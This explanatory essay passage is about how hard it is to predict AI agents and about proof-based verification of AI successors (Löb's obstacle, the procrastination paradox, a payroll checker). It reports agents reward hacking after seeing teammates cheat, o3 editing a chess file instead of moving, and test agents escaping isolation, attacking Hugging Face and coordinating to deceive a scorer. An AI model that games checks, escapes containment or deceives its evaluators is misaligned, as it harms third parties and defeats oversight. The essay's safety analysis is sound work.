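A small change in working conditions can sometimes change how AI agents pursue a goal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, as did 34 per cent of those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent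 of those that hadn't seen any earlier work.

A company that tested its agents one at a time could therefore accurately record good behaviour and still be badly wrong about how the same agents would behave in a team. It could test them in teams, but it would first have to suspect that teamwork made a difference.

A new version of a system may also behave quite differently from the old one, and a forecaster can't assume that it will be better or worse. In the chess experiment, o3 hacked more often than o1-preview, while in Gray Swan's tests, cheating fell from 14.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5.

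New abilities also make prediction harder, because a system's past behaviour doesn't show what it would do with abilities it lacked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the test's closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Earlier systems that lacked the skill to escape would have stayed inside whether or not they were inclined to leave.

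### Approving a design without naming its actions

Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. The online entry *Vingean reflection* uses that term for this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict, especially a system much like oneself. An AI system that designed a more capable successor would face the same problem as the programmers.

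The idea is to prove something about every action the successor might take, without working out which actions it will take. In symbols, the statement to prove is

$$\forall a\,\big(\text{Does}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)\big),$$

which reads "for every action $a$, if the system does $a$, then $a$ is safe". Arbital expresses this as a rule that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". Checking the actions one by one would be hopeless even for modest plans.

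The payroll company could use a simple proof of this form. Suppose it lets the AI system propose edits, but only a separate checking program can install them. Let $A(e)$ mean that edit $e$ reaches the real payroll program, $C(e)$ that the checker has accepted it, and $B(e)$ that it changes which bank accounts receive the wages. Then

$$\begin{aligned} &\forall e\,\big(A(e) \rightarrow C(e)\big)\\ &\forall e\,\big(C(e) \rightarrow \neg B(e)\big)\\ \text{so}\quad &\forall e\,\big(A(e) \rightarrow \neg B(e)\big). \end{aligned}$$

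The first line is about who has permission to install edits, and the second is about the checker, which can be much simpler than the AI system. Neither requires predicting what the system will write. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that judges every possible edit correctly, but this one can reject any edit it cannot verify. This preserves the guarantee, but the company loses some good repairs.

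The guarantee covers only the actions and the harm that the proof mentions. In Palisade's experiment, a proof that every chess move was legal would have been useless, because o3 changed the file instead of making a move. The company's proof would fail if the system installed an edit without using the checker, and the proof doesn't rule out an edit that pays everyone twice.

The reasoning becomes harder when an AI system approves a successor that also relies on proofs. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve it, the original system has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the original system has to trust its own proofs in general. *AI reflection problem* writes this as

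$$\text{AI} \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P,$$

meaning that the AI can prove, for any statement $P$, "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true". That sounds harmless, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it disastrous. If a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for some statement, it can also prove $P$ itself. A system that trusted all its proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1.

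The system can safely trust a successor with weaker rules of proof. But that successor could only trust one with still weaker rules, and after enough generations the rules might be too weak to be useful. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that a careless way round this obstacle creates another problem, which they call the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent might have to pay a tax bill at some point but not mind when. Today's version trusts tomorrow's version to make sure that the bill gets paid, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the bill is never paid, even though each version has what looks like a proof that it will be.

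Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argued for studying models of agents that reason about their successors only in abstract terms. In the usual model, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, so to calculate the value of building a successor, it would have to work out what the successor would do in each situation. They thought that formal proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning, but that real systems were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

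The report clarified the problem but didn't solve it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) had already found technical ways to avoid Löb's obstacle, but they called their extension to agents that reason with probabilities "very crude". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected value would keep their properties from one version to the next. Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, so this is a more promising model of real systems.

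These results concern idealised agents with mathematically defined goals and reasoning. Nobody can yet define a large language model's goals and reasoning this way, so the payroll company could much more easily prove things about the checker than about the system whose edits it checks.
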